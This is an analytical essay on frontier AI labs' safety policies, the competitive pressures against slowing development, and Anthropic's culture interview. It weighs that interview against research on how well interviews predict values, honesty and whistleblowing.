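Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, the same month it clashed with the military. Under the new version, it would consider a delay if it judged that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on risk.

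Anthropic reasoned that the world may end up less safe if a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that promises to act alone made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. He may be right, but a promise to pause is only needed when pausing would hurt the business, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition increased.

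The condition about leading the race is also easy to dispute. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September that Anthropic was winning. Mowshowitz thought its models had just gone through a period of lower quality. Managers who didn't want to slow down could choose whichever assessment suited them.

In the April 2025 version of its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026 because many of the dangers had been theoretical when it wrote most of the text in 2023, so the new rules could be stricter.

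Days before OpenAI announced its pause that August, Anthropic said it did not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. In November METR, the independent evaluator, said Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much its AI progress was accelerating. The experiments with auditors would lead one to expect this kind of error, although one understatement doesn't prove that commercial interest biased the company's judgement.

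### Why a shareholder might sign a letter asking for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported the launch, and Willison later counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wrote that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

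Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared AI labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory, where each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both are better off if they both cooperate than if neither does.

Suppose companies A and B are each worth $1,000 billion as long as no AI disaster happens. If both race, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that makes both worthless. If both slow down, the chance is 10%. If only one slows down, the chance is 15%, and the company that races takes customers from the other, which raises its own value to $1,400 billion and cuts its rival's to $600 billion. Multiplying each value by the chance of avoiding disaster gives the expected values in the table.

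| | B races | B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | A: $800 billion, B: $800 billion | A: $1,190 billion, B: $510 billion |
| **A slows down** | A: $510 billion, B: $1,190 billion | A: $900 billion, B: $900 billion |

A's shareholders are $290 billion better off if A races, whether B races or slows down, so they should oppose A slowing down alone. But a law that makes both companies slow down raises the value of their shares from $800 billion to $900 billion. They should support it even if the delay itself takes up to 11% off the value of each company.

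A shareholder who cares only about money and an employee who cares only about safety therefore both have a reason to sign the letter. Signing is good evidence that someone takes the danger seriously, because even the shareholder gains from a joint slowdown only if it lowers the risk. It is much weaker evidence that the person would accept a loss to reduce the danger.

Opposition to a unilateral slowdown is just as hard to interpret. In the example, A reduces the chance of disaster from 20% to 15% by slowing down alone, so someone who cares only about safety should want A to slow down. But if B is more reckless, and its taking the lead would raise the chance to 25%, the same person should want A to keep racing. Anthropic's argument for staying at the front depends on something like the second set of numbers, and nobody knows how to measure them.

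The table also treats the choice as a single, isolated decision, but companies can watch and copy each other, and a company that expects to be copied loses less by going first. Grech (2026) writes in *Dario Is Right* that when Amodei promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman promised the same for OpenAI within hours.

### What Amodei proposed, and what Anthropic did alone

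Amodei made that promise in an essay published on 12 September. It was the only one of his three steps that Anthropic would take whatever its rivals did. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Coordination corresponds to the two boxes in the table where both companies make the same choice.

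Anthropic had argued that a pause by one company would achieve little. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company as saying, "It would change who the front-runner is." Mowshowitz found the same position in the prospectus in October. He also thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to appeal to investors.

He seems to have been right, because on 30 November Amodei announced costly measures that Anthropic was taking without its rivals. The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it against theft. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and it was moving more than 100 people from its main capability teams to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident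 had prompted the delay.

He wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial in a race" in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improving AI for a leap in its Gemini models, so Anthropic could not assume that its competitors would wait.

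The shares were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading that day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). They were back near $83 three days later. Neither movement can safely be attributed to the delay, but the early rise doesn't support the idea that any delay will make the share price collapse.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model in research to improve the abilities of future ones. Amodei calls this an experiment and may lengthen it. He proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, along with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training.

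Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer of a 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

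Amodei still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he names no test result that would lead it to that conclusion.

### The charges of regulatory capture and illegal agreement

Critics suspect Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit its own interests. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, used the term about the November plan. Scientific American described similar suspicions about an earlier call for a pause, which came days after Anthropic had filed confidentially for its IPO. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects that he was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Delaying the IPO is a weak test of his concern, since it would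 not have made any model safer, and the money raised makes it easier to afford delaying a model.

The November plan only partly fits the charge. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules, and that he doesn't want compliance with regulation to protect companies from lawsuits. A company looking for protection would normally ask for both. The waiting period would also be hardest on whichever company had the strongest model. But Amodei supports bills that would restrict China's access to advanced chips, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. A company worth over a trillion dollars can also pay for risk assessments more easily than a new company could.

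Karpf's objection to the evaluators is more practical. Amodei compares them to the officials who work inside banks, but banks obey those officials because the government can punish banks that don't, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators. Making evaluators compulsory, as Amodei proposed in November, would answer the objection if the law included penalties.

Companies that try to arrange a slowdown among themselves also risk breaking competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce because customers end up with less for their money. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*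 (2026). Publicly supporting the same policy is not usually enough to prove an agreement, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage private talks.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the competition experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Altman said safety work need not wait for an exemption. Neither company needed one to delay its own models in 2026.

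## Anthropic's interview question about a share price of zero

Anthropic asks some job candidates to imagine that the company gives up AI for safety reasons and its shares become worthless. Mills reported the question in August 2026, three months before the flotation. By then, Dario Amodei was worried that new recruits were coming for the money, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

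### What candidates go through

Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview about values and conduct, separate from the tests of skill. A former employee told Mills that interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script, which could explain why candidates remember the question differently. One recalled being asked about the shares falling to zero, while others recalled a more general question about safety measures that reduce revenue. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

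The conversation lasts an hour, according to *Anthropic’s Interview Process & Questions*, a guide by the practice-interview company interviewing.io that draws on talks with Anthropic engineers in 2026. Several candidates compared the conversation to therapy because the interviewer kept asking how they had felt. Exponent, another interview-preparation company, warns that an interviewer may spend several minutes probing one answer.

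Accounts differ on when Anthropic began asking the question. Two former employees told Mills that it was not previously part of the process, but posts on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing employers, suggest that candidates were already getting it in 2025. In a talk published by Bain Capital Ventures, Daniela Amodei said that Anthropic has had a culture interview "since day one". The question is probably newer than the interview, and because there is no fixed script, some interviewers may have started asking it well before others, which would explain the differing accounts.

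One candidate wrote on Blind, "I was honest and said no, I would not be happy". The writer wanted to do good while building a business that lasts, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the answer led to a rejection. Someone committed to the mission could reasonably give the same answer. An engineer could be miserable about losing her savings and still support the shutdown, and it is more important for Anthropic to know whether she would support it than how she would feel.

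Candidates cannot negotiate their pay. Amodei was similarly firm in 2025, when Meta was offering researchers enormous sums. He refused to match its offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, according to OODA Loop. Fixed offers prevent haggling, but they do little to deter people motivated by money if the standard offer is very large. Anthropic advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for one senior grade of software engineer, Fore reported, and shares come on top of that. When Amodei's worry became public, critics pointed out that his company pays the most, according to The Next Web.

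### Why a good answer may mean little

Candidates lose nothing by saying that the mission matters more to them than the shares, because the answer is not binding and the share price may never fall to zero. A candidate who cares only about money can therefore give this answer as easily as one who would really accept the loss.

Candidates can also easily guess the answer Anthropic wants. Its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, lists "Put the mission first" among the company's values and calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions". The page also tells rejected candidates that they can apply again after twelve months, so the frank writer on Blind could return with a better answer.

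Some candidates pay for private coaching, which Fore reports can cost more than $4,000. For someone hoping for $2 million in shares, coaching at that price is worth buying even if it raises the chance of an offer by only one in 500. Interviewing.io sells individual coaching by an Anthropic engineer, who is supposed to know what interviewers look for in each round.

Even its free guide advises candidates to be sceptical, because interviewers prefer thoughtful disagreement to enthusiasm. It also explains that an unrehearsed answer sounds messier and more personal than a rehearsed one, and that the speaker may start in the wrong place and then correct themselves. A good actor can practise sounding that way. But the guide also tells people to prepare by reading Amodei's long essays on the risks and benefits of AI and forming their own view of them. A few may become more worried about AI as a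 result, and the coaching would then have made them better candidates, not only helped them answer the question.

The question also leaves out the hardest part of a real case, which is deciding whether the company must stop. In the question, the company has already made that decision, and the candidate only has to accept the result. In practice, staff would be arguing over ambiguous test results, and the likely loss would be a fraction of the share price. Someone could sincerely accept a fall to zero for the sake of safety and still be too quick to conclude that a particular model is safe.

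### What coaching does to the odds

Suppose 100 candidates are good enough to do the job, and 60 of them are committed to the mission, meaning that they would make personal sacrifices for it. If the culture interview passes 90% of the committed candidates and 30% of the others, 54 committed candidates and 12 others will pass. The interview therefore raises the proportion who are committed from 60% to 82%.

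If coaching raises the others' pass rate from 30% to 70%, the same 54 committed people pass, but so do 28 others, and the committed share of those who pass drops to 66%. That is only six percentage points above their share of everyone interviewed. The interviewers also reject 18 people, six of whom are committed.

The interview can also do harm if committed candidates are more likely to answer as frankly as the writer on Blind and interviewers mark them down for it. The last row of the table covers the case where only 60% of committed people pass.

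| | Committed people who pass | Others who pass | Committed share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No culture interview | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Interview, no coaching | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| Interview, others coached | 54 | 28 | 66% |
| Interview, others coached, frank answers marked down | 36 | 28 | 56% |

These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any pass rates. The interview improves the mix only to the extent that committed people pass more often than the others. If 90% of committed people pass, they are three times as likely to pass as the others when 30% of the others pass, but only about 1.3 times as likely when 70% do. If 60% of committed people and 70% of the others pass, Anthropic would get a better mix by choosing candidates at random.

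Interviewing.io, citing Anthropic's recruiters, says that most candidates who fail do so in the values round. Interviewing.io sells preparation for that round and gains if people fear it. Even if the claim is correct, a high failure rate would not show that the round rejects the right people.

### The case for asking anyway

The question could discourage uncommitted people from applying, because since August 2026 anyone who looks up the hiring process can learn that Anthropic might ask it. If it put off half of the 40 uncommitted people in the example, 54 committed people and 14 others would pass. Coaching would then matter much less, since 79% of the new staff would be committed. But it is hard to see why half would stay away, when someone who wants the shares loses only a few hours by applying and saying what the interviewer wants to hear. The question would mainly put off people who dislike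 pretending, and there may not be many of them among those who come for the money.

Recruits also learn from the question what the company might one day ask of them. If Anthropic stopped work on a model and its share price collapsed, its leaders could remind staff that they had heard about this possibility before they joined, which might make an angry reaction a little less likely. OpenAI's experience suggests the effect would be small. Its employees had accepted in writing that the mission might cost them their whole stake, and in 2023 almost all of them still threatened to leave. However, they were reacting to a board that would not explain itself. Staff might behave differently if a chief executive they trusted showed them evidence of danger.

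Anthropic may learn more from other parts of its hiring process than from this question. According to interviewing.io, Anthropic asks referees how a candidate handled conflict and ethical friction in earlier jobs. A candidate can't invent this history as easily, because a former colleague has to confirm it. The request for a real moral quandary has some of the same advantage. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI and knows the field well, thinks Anthropic screens candidates decently, though this is his judgement rather than a measured result.

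Ivan Vendrov, who joined Anthropic in late 2022, recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had. He couldn't quite tell whether he would still get the job if he refused, and he agreed. On a grant of $2 million, such a pledge would cost $1.33 million, so someone who had come for the money would have to give up most of it or break a promise. Vendrov was writing from memory four years later, and the shares seemed unlikely to be worth much when he made the pledge, so it felt less expensive than it would now. Willingness to give to charity also doesn't show willingness to delay a dangerous model. Still, the pledge separated candidates who came for the money from those who came for the mission better than a question about how they would feel if their shares became worthless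 can.

Anthropic now offers to match staff donations one for one, up to a quarter of the equity grant. Someone with a $2 million grant could give $500,000 and have the company add another $500,000. The scheme is optional and starts after a person is hired, so it cannot help interviewers choose candidates, though Anthropic could learn something about its staff from how they use it.

### From forty people to more than 5,000

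Vendrov remembers about forty people in the office when he arrived, and their motives already differed. At lunch one colleague said they were all there because they worried about AI destroying humanity. Another replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and there was an awkward pause. After the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder complained that it set the wrong tone and said he would rather serve rice and beans. Vendrov warns that these are one junior employee's memories of a few months, and that he remembers the tense moments best.

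By the time it went public, Anthropic had 5,300 employees. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most early recruits came from the AI safety community. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers. These groups are too small to fill thousands of jobs, particularly in sales and support. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

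Some of that community has also turned against the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". If such researchers stop applying, a smaller share of applicants will be committed, and the interview can only select from those who apply. In the example, if only 40 of the 100 candidates were committed, 46% of those hired through the coached interview would be committed, down from 66%.

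Amodei said in February 2026 that he probably spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time keeping the culture intact, according to Fortune. He writes essays and long internal memos and talks to the whole staff twice a month, in sessions employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026).

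The interview question probably makes staff more willing to accept a slowdown that Amodei orders, but it could make them less willing to accept one that he opposes. Employees now have votes that can help the founders overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so Anthropic's interviewers are choosing some of the people who may decide a dispute between the founders and the Trust. The reported questions don't distinguish loyalty to the mission from loyalty to the chief executive, and in 2023 most of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board.

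### What other laboratories do, and the missing results

OpenAI's leaders talk about motives similarly. Parekh recalls in *AI* that while Meta was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers in 2025, Altman told them in a memo that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". But the memo went to existing staff, so it did not screen candidates. No public report describes OpenAI or Google DeepMind asking candidates about a collapse in the share price, though this may only mean that no candidate has told a journalist about it. The question would also make less sense at Google DeepMind, because its parent company earns most of its money from advertising and its shares would still be worth a great deal if it gave up frontier AI.

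Little is known about screening at smaller laboratories either, though several have had trouble keeping people. Axios reports that Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, lost four co-founders within a year. Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, lost its chief executive to Meta. Co-founders usually know each other far better than an interviewer can know a candidate, yet these companies could not predict who would stay. Not all of them left for money. Lilian Weng said that being a co-founder of Thinking Machines was affecting her health, and other researchers move to get more computing power or more say over what they build.

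To spread Anthropic's practices to its rivals, Amodei asks people who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He said in 2024 that "after that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it" and copies the practice, according to Fore (2026), *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned*. This puts some useful pressure on competitors. But the recruits' explanations are weak evidence of why people join, because a new recruit has an obvious reason to give the chief executive a high-minded answer.

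No AI company has published results that would show whether its screening works. Amodei says that Anthropic has turned down many very talented people over their character, and that this is why staff stay. He adds that two people who left came back within two weeks and apologised, according to Moneycontrol's *Anthropic News* (2026). But people also stay because they have unvested shares, and the value of Anthropic's shares has risen enormously.

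Staying at a company is a poor test of commitment. Jacob Coxon presumably passed a culture interview in 2026, since every candidate has one, and he resigned over safety before any of his shares had vested. By Amodei's measure he was a failure of the hiring process, but he put safety before his shares, which is roughly what candidates are asked to imagine in the question about a share price of zero.

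## What studies of interviews show about detecting values and predicting conduct

No AI company has published results for its own screening, so the best evidence comes from other employers. Researchers have mostly measured whether a hiring method predicts how well people do the job and whether they stay. No known study has tested whether an interview can identify people who would give up money for their employer's mission, but existing studies show how much an hour's conversation can reveal and how well people predict their own conduct.

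### How well interviews predict job performance

Psychologists judge a hiring method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and a later outcome, usually a supervisor's rating of their work. A validity of 0 means the scores don't help predict the outcome, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recalculated the validity of common hiring methods from earlier reviews. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a set scale, had the highest validity, at 0.42. Unstructured interviews, in which the conversation follows no set plan, had a validity of only 0.19.

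Even with a validity of 0.42, interviews lead to many hiring mistakes. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs, and the company hires the 100 with the best interview scores. About 64 of its recruits would come from the better half of the applicants and 36 from the worse half, compared with about 50 from each if it chose at random. If a company hired only the top-scoring tenth of applicants, about 79 of every 100 recruits would come from the better half. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for hiring half the applicants with other methods, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

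| Method | Older estimate | Revised estimate | Recruits from the better half, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64 |
| Questionnaire about past life, scored by what predicted success before | 0.35 | 0.38 | 62 |
| Sample of the work itself | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 60 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56 |

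Most of the older estimates, from 1998, were too high, often because researchers had applied a correction too widely. If a company hires only people who do well on a test, it never sees how the low scorers would have performed, so the test looks less useful than it is. Researchers correct for this by raising the correlation between test scores and job performance. The correction makes sense when the company used that test to choose its staff. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers had tested employees whom the company had hired in some other way, so there were plenty of low scorers to observe. Earlier reviews raised those results by the same large amount. In one review of structured interviews, this correction alone raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.51.

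Other psychologists have objected that low scorers can be scarce among existing employees too. In a follow-up article, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reply that this makes a real difference only if the company originally hired a tenth of its applicants or fewer, using a method whose results were very similar to those of the one under study. They think few of the studies fit that description. The two reviews behind the figure of 0.42 found lower correlations, 0.28 and 0.36, before correcting for anything, including the unreliability of supervisors' ratings.

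These figures suggest that the earlier example, in which the culture interview passed 54 committed candidates and 12 others, was optimistic. If an interview also passed 66 of the 100 candidates but was only as good at detecting commitment as a structured interview is at predicting job performance, it would pass about 46 committed people and 20 others. The committed share would rise from 60% of candidates to roughly 70% of those who passed, instead of 82%. Coaching could reduce that share further.

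Commitment is probably harder to predict than performance. A supervisor sees an employee's work every week, while a company may go years without facing a decision that shows who would accept a loss for the mission. Supervisors' ratings could even be misleading about commitment, since the most committed researcher on a team might get its worst review for repeatedly arguing for a delay.

### Matching values and testing integrity

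Employers have long tried to hire people who share their values, a match that psychologists call person–organisation fit. Arthur, Bell and colleagues (2006) reviewed 36 samples with 5,377 people in *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making* and found a correlation of only 0.15 between fit and job performance. In studies of values alone, the correlation was 0.14. It was somewhat stronger, at 0.22, for behaviour such as helping colleagues and supporting the organisation beyond one's own tasks, which is arguably closer to what a mission-driven company wants.

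Shared values were a better predictor of who would stay, with a correlation of 0.38, though this comes from only five samples and 942 people. This gives some support to Dario Amodei's claim that Anthropic keeps its staff because it screens them for character. But people who agree with their employer may stay because they are comfortable. Arthur and colleagues found that about half of the link between fit and staying disappeared once they accounted for how satisfied people were and how attached they felt to the organisation. A company that has drifted from its mission may need some of these people to object or leave.

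The studies of job performance all measured the fit of people who already had the job, and who therefore had less reason to pretend than applicants do. But the people who fitted worst may already have left or never joined, which could make fit look less important than it is. The US Office of Personnel Management suggests in *Job-Fit Measures* that employers can give fit questionnaires early, so that applicants who don't like what they see can drop out. It says research on using them to reject people is "still in its infancy".

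Integrity tests come closer to measuring character. They are questionnaires that ask, directly or indirectly, about things like honesty and attitudes to rules. Two large reviews give different estimates of how well they predict job performance. The first, from 1993, gives a validity of 0.44 as recalculated by Sackett and colleagues, and the second gives 0.18. Each covered about two dozen studies of real applicants, with around 7,000 people in total, and roughly half of the studies in the second review were also in the first.

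The 1993 review included a lot of unpublished data from companies that sell the tests and have an interest in good results. The later one had stricter rules about which studies to include. Either difference might explain the gap, but two psychologists who examined both reviews closely could not reconcile them, partly because neither gives enough detail for anyone to redo the work. Sackett and colleagues got 0.31 by averaging the two results. An employer can't conclude much from that average without knowing why the results differ.

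Even the higher figure would be of limited use to an AI company. An employee who follows every rule and would never steal may be especially likely to go along with a launch once their boss has approved it.

### How often candidates shade their answers

Levashina and Campion (2007), in *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview*, developed a questionnaire that asks people how they behaved in job interviews. Over 90% of the undergraduate candidates admitted to some faking. Much of it was mild, such as making an achievement sound slightly more impressive than it was. Between 28% and 75% admitted to something closer to lying, depending on the behaviour. These figures come from students' own reports, but people don't usually exaggerate how much they lie. Experienced engineers may behave differently.

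Interviewers can't count on noticing when a candidate lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined experiments in which people tried to tell lies from truths without special aids, and found that they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Interviewers have some advantages over the people in those experiments, such as knowing the field and being able to check facts afterwards, but they can't check a candidate's claim that she would be at peace with losing her shares.

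In an experiment, Levashina and Campion found that candidates faked less when asked what they had done in earlier situations than when asked what they would do in imaginary ones. Follow-up questions increased faking, perhaps because they show candidates what the interviewer is looking for. Anthropic's interviewers reportedly ask about a real moral quandary and then probe the answer for several minutes. The evidence supports asking about a real quandary, but the probing might do more harm than good.

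A second reason to ask about past behaviour is that the best methods on Sackett and colleagues' list tend, as they note, to sample the behaviour the job requires. These methods either have candidates do some of the work or ask them to "tell me about a time when" they did something similar. Written tests that describe a situation and ask for the best response have a validity of about 0.26, well below that of structured interviews. The gap may not be due only to the hypothetical questions, since the two methods differ in other ways too.

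Questionnaires about people's past lives predicted job performance better when employers scored the answers by checking which ones had gone with good performance among earlier staff (validity of about 0.40) than when experts decided which answers ought to matter (0.22). The gap remained in 18 studies that scored the same questions both ways. This is a reason for caution in designing culture interviews. Anthropic's share-price question seems closer to the experts' approach, because it sounds as if it should reveal commitment, but no published evidence shows that it does.

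Levashina and Campion did their research long before chatbots. A candidate can now ask a chatbot for a convincing story about a moral dilemma, including false starts, and practise it for almost nothing. In a video interview, they might read the answers off a second screen. Checking such stories with former colleagues is therefore probably more valuable now.

### What people say they would do

An honest candidate can still be wrong about how they would act. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, put each of 600 Italian students in one of six situations. In the basic version, a psychologist told a student about his research on sensory deprivation, in which people are cut off from sights and sounds. He said that earlier participants had suffered anxiety and hallucinations, and that he had refused to let some of them stop. Now he wanted to run the study for three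 days instead of one. He asked the student to write an enthusiastic advertisement for it that left out the dangers, and made it clear that he cared more about his career than about anyone's safety.

Only 21% refused, whereas 86% of another group of students, who read a description of the same scene, said they would refuse. If the two groups were alike, as they should be after random assignment, at least 65 of every 100 students were wrong about what they would do. The students had very little to lose by refusing, because the psychologist had already paid them their €4 and the consent form said they could withdraw without losing it.

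The researchers took the set-up from an earlier experiment in Amsterdam, which also gave students an easy way to report the psychologist. The room contained forms from a research ethics committee and a box to put them in. Of 138 students who only imagined the situation, 65% said they would report him and 4% that they would do as he asked. Of the 149 who faced him, 9% reported him and 77% did as he asked.

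Bocchiaro and Zimbardo caution that asking "What would you do?" hints that something is wrong, which may have pushed people towards the noble answer. They add that some students may have thought they were just helping a pleasant researcher. However, a job interview gives the same hint much more strongly.

The students also had only a few minutes to decide, whereas an AI researcher might have days to think about a worrying test result and talk to friends. That could make the researcher braver, but it would also leave more time to think about their mortgage and the value of their shares.

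### Do intentions to report wrongdoing predict reports?

Surveys of employees suggest the same conclusion as the experiments, but less clearly. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would report it than to whether they had done so. A profile of the ideal whistleblower based on stated intentions may therefore not fit the people who actually report wrongdoing.

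The review found only two studies that compared what people intended with what they did, and these suggested that intentions and actions were unrelated. In *On the Appropriatness of Research Design*, Bjørkelo and Bye checked 40 later publications that cited the review and found that none had examined the relationship. They also think some of the contradictions come from timing. Studies of intentions ask about people's views before they decide, whereas studies of real cases ask afterwards, when the experience may have changed those views. For example, the review found that the threat of retaliation put people off in imaginary cases but made no difference in real ones. Yet someone who has been punished for reporting fraud will naturally say that retaliation is likely, which can hide that fear of retaliation kept others quiet.

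Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, tried to compare intentions and conduct in a single survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Almost one in five had suspected a serious economic crime at their current company and, judging from his figures, a little over 40% of that group had reported it. Those who had not suspected a crime rated how likely they would be to report one, and their average was 3.35 on a five-point scale. The average for real cases was 2.70, counting a report as five and silence as one.

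In Oelrich's survey, fear of retaliation weighed about four times as heavily in real cases as in imagined ones, although the difference disappeared in one of his alternative calculations. He also asked people about real cases after the event, so the problem of timing applies to his survey as well. If he is right, candidates for jobs at AI companies will tend to underestimate how much fear of losing their shares will influence them, because someone who has no shares yet can't easily imagine risking $10 million of them.

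He does not think studies of intentions are useless, because broadly the same factors seemed to matter in both groups, though to different degrees. Another survey, reported by Chicago Booth Review, casts some doubt on that. The 150 respondents, from many professions, were poor at predicting how much concern for others and loyalty matter in whistleblowing, and they overestimated the importance of their organisation. People seem to misjudge what would motivate them, but the studies differ on the direction of the error.

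Character appears to make some difference. In the Italian experiments, students who scored lower on a test of submission to authority were more likely to refuse. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer et al., 2024) also concludes from earlier studies that certain traits explain a meaningful part of why some people report wrongdoing and others don't. In Amsterdam, a test of six broad personality traits didn't distinguish the students who reported the psychologist from the rest, but only 14 students reported him, too few to detect anything except a very large difference. An employer may therefore be able to learn something about how a candidate would act, but the situation will probably matter a great deal too.

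### What an AI company could do differently

The easiest improvement would be to structure the interviews. Anthropic's interviewers reportedly have no full script. If they asked every candidate the same questions and scored the answers against written examples of good and bad ones, the scores would at least be comparable. But interview coaches could learn a fixed list more easily, so the company would need to change the questions often.

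Having several interviewers score each candidate separately before they compare notes would help. Even supervisors who know an employee's work well agree only moderately about it. Sackett and colleagues assume a correlation of 0.60 between two supervisors' ratings of the same employee. If two interviewers agreed that closely, averaging their scores would raise a validity of 0.30 to about 0.34. This small gain would shrink if both interviewers had the same blind spot.

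Evidence that the candidate once gave up or risked something on principle, confirmed by someone who was there, would be better still. They might have turned down a bonus to avoid misleading a customer, or held up a product that their boss wanted to ship. No study has checked whether such choices predict sacrifice for a mission, but they are harder to fake than an opinion and show what someone did under pressure. However, a 24-year-old may never have faced such a choice, and someone with rich parents can more easily afford to resign on principle than someone supporting a family. The method may also favour people who quarrel with every employer, and it only helps a company that wants to hire people who make such choices. Daniel Kokotajlo put most of his family's wealth at risk so that he could criticise OpenAI. Few candidates will have risked as much, but many managers would hesitate to hire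 him because of it.

Anthropic is large enough to test its own interview. It could hide the scores from managers and later compare them with employees' conduct, such as whether they raised a safety concern when a project was late. The company would never learn how the people it rejected would have behaved, the same problem that misled psychologists about their tests. It could partly address this by giving the interview to long-serving staff whose conduct it already knows. Serious tests of commitment are rare, so collecting enough cases might take years.

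The more a company selects for shared values, the more it risks hiring people who merely think alike. Arthur and colleagues describe a theory in which people join organisations that resemble them, organisations hire people who resemble their staff, and those who don't fit leave. The remaining group gets on well and may stop questioning itself. At an AI company, an interviewer could easily mistake agreement about the dangers of AI, or admiration for the chief executive's essays, for willingness to make a sacrifice. An applicant who thinks the company should not be racing at all might fail the interview, even if they would be the first to object to a reckless release.

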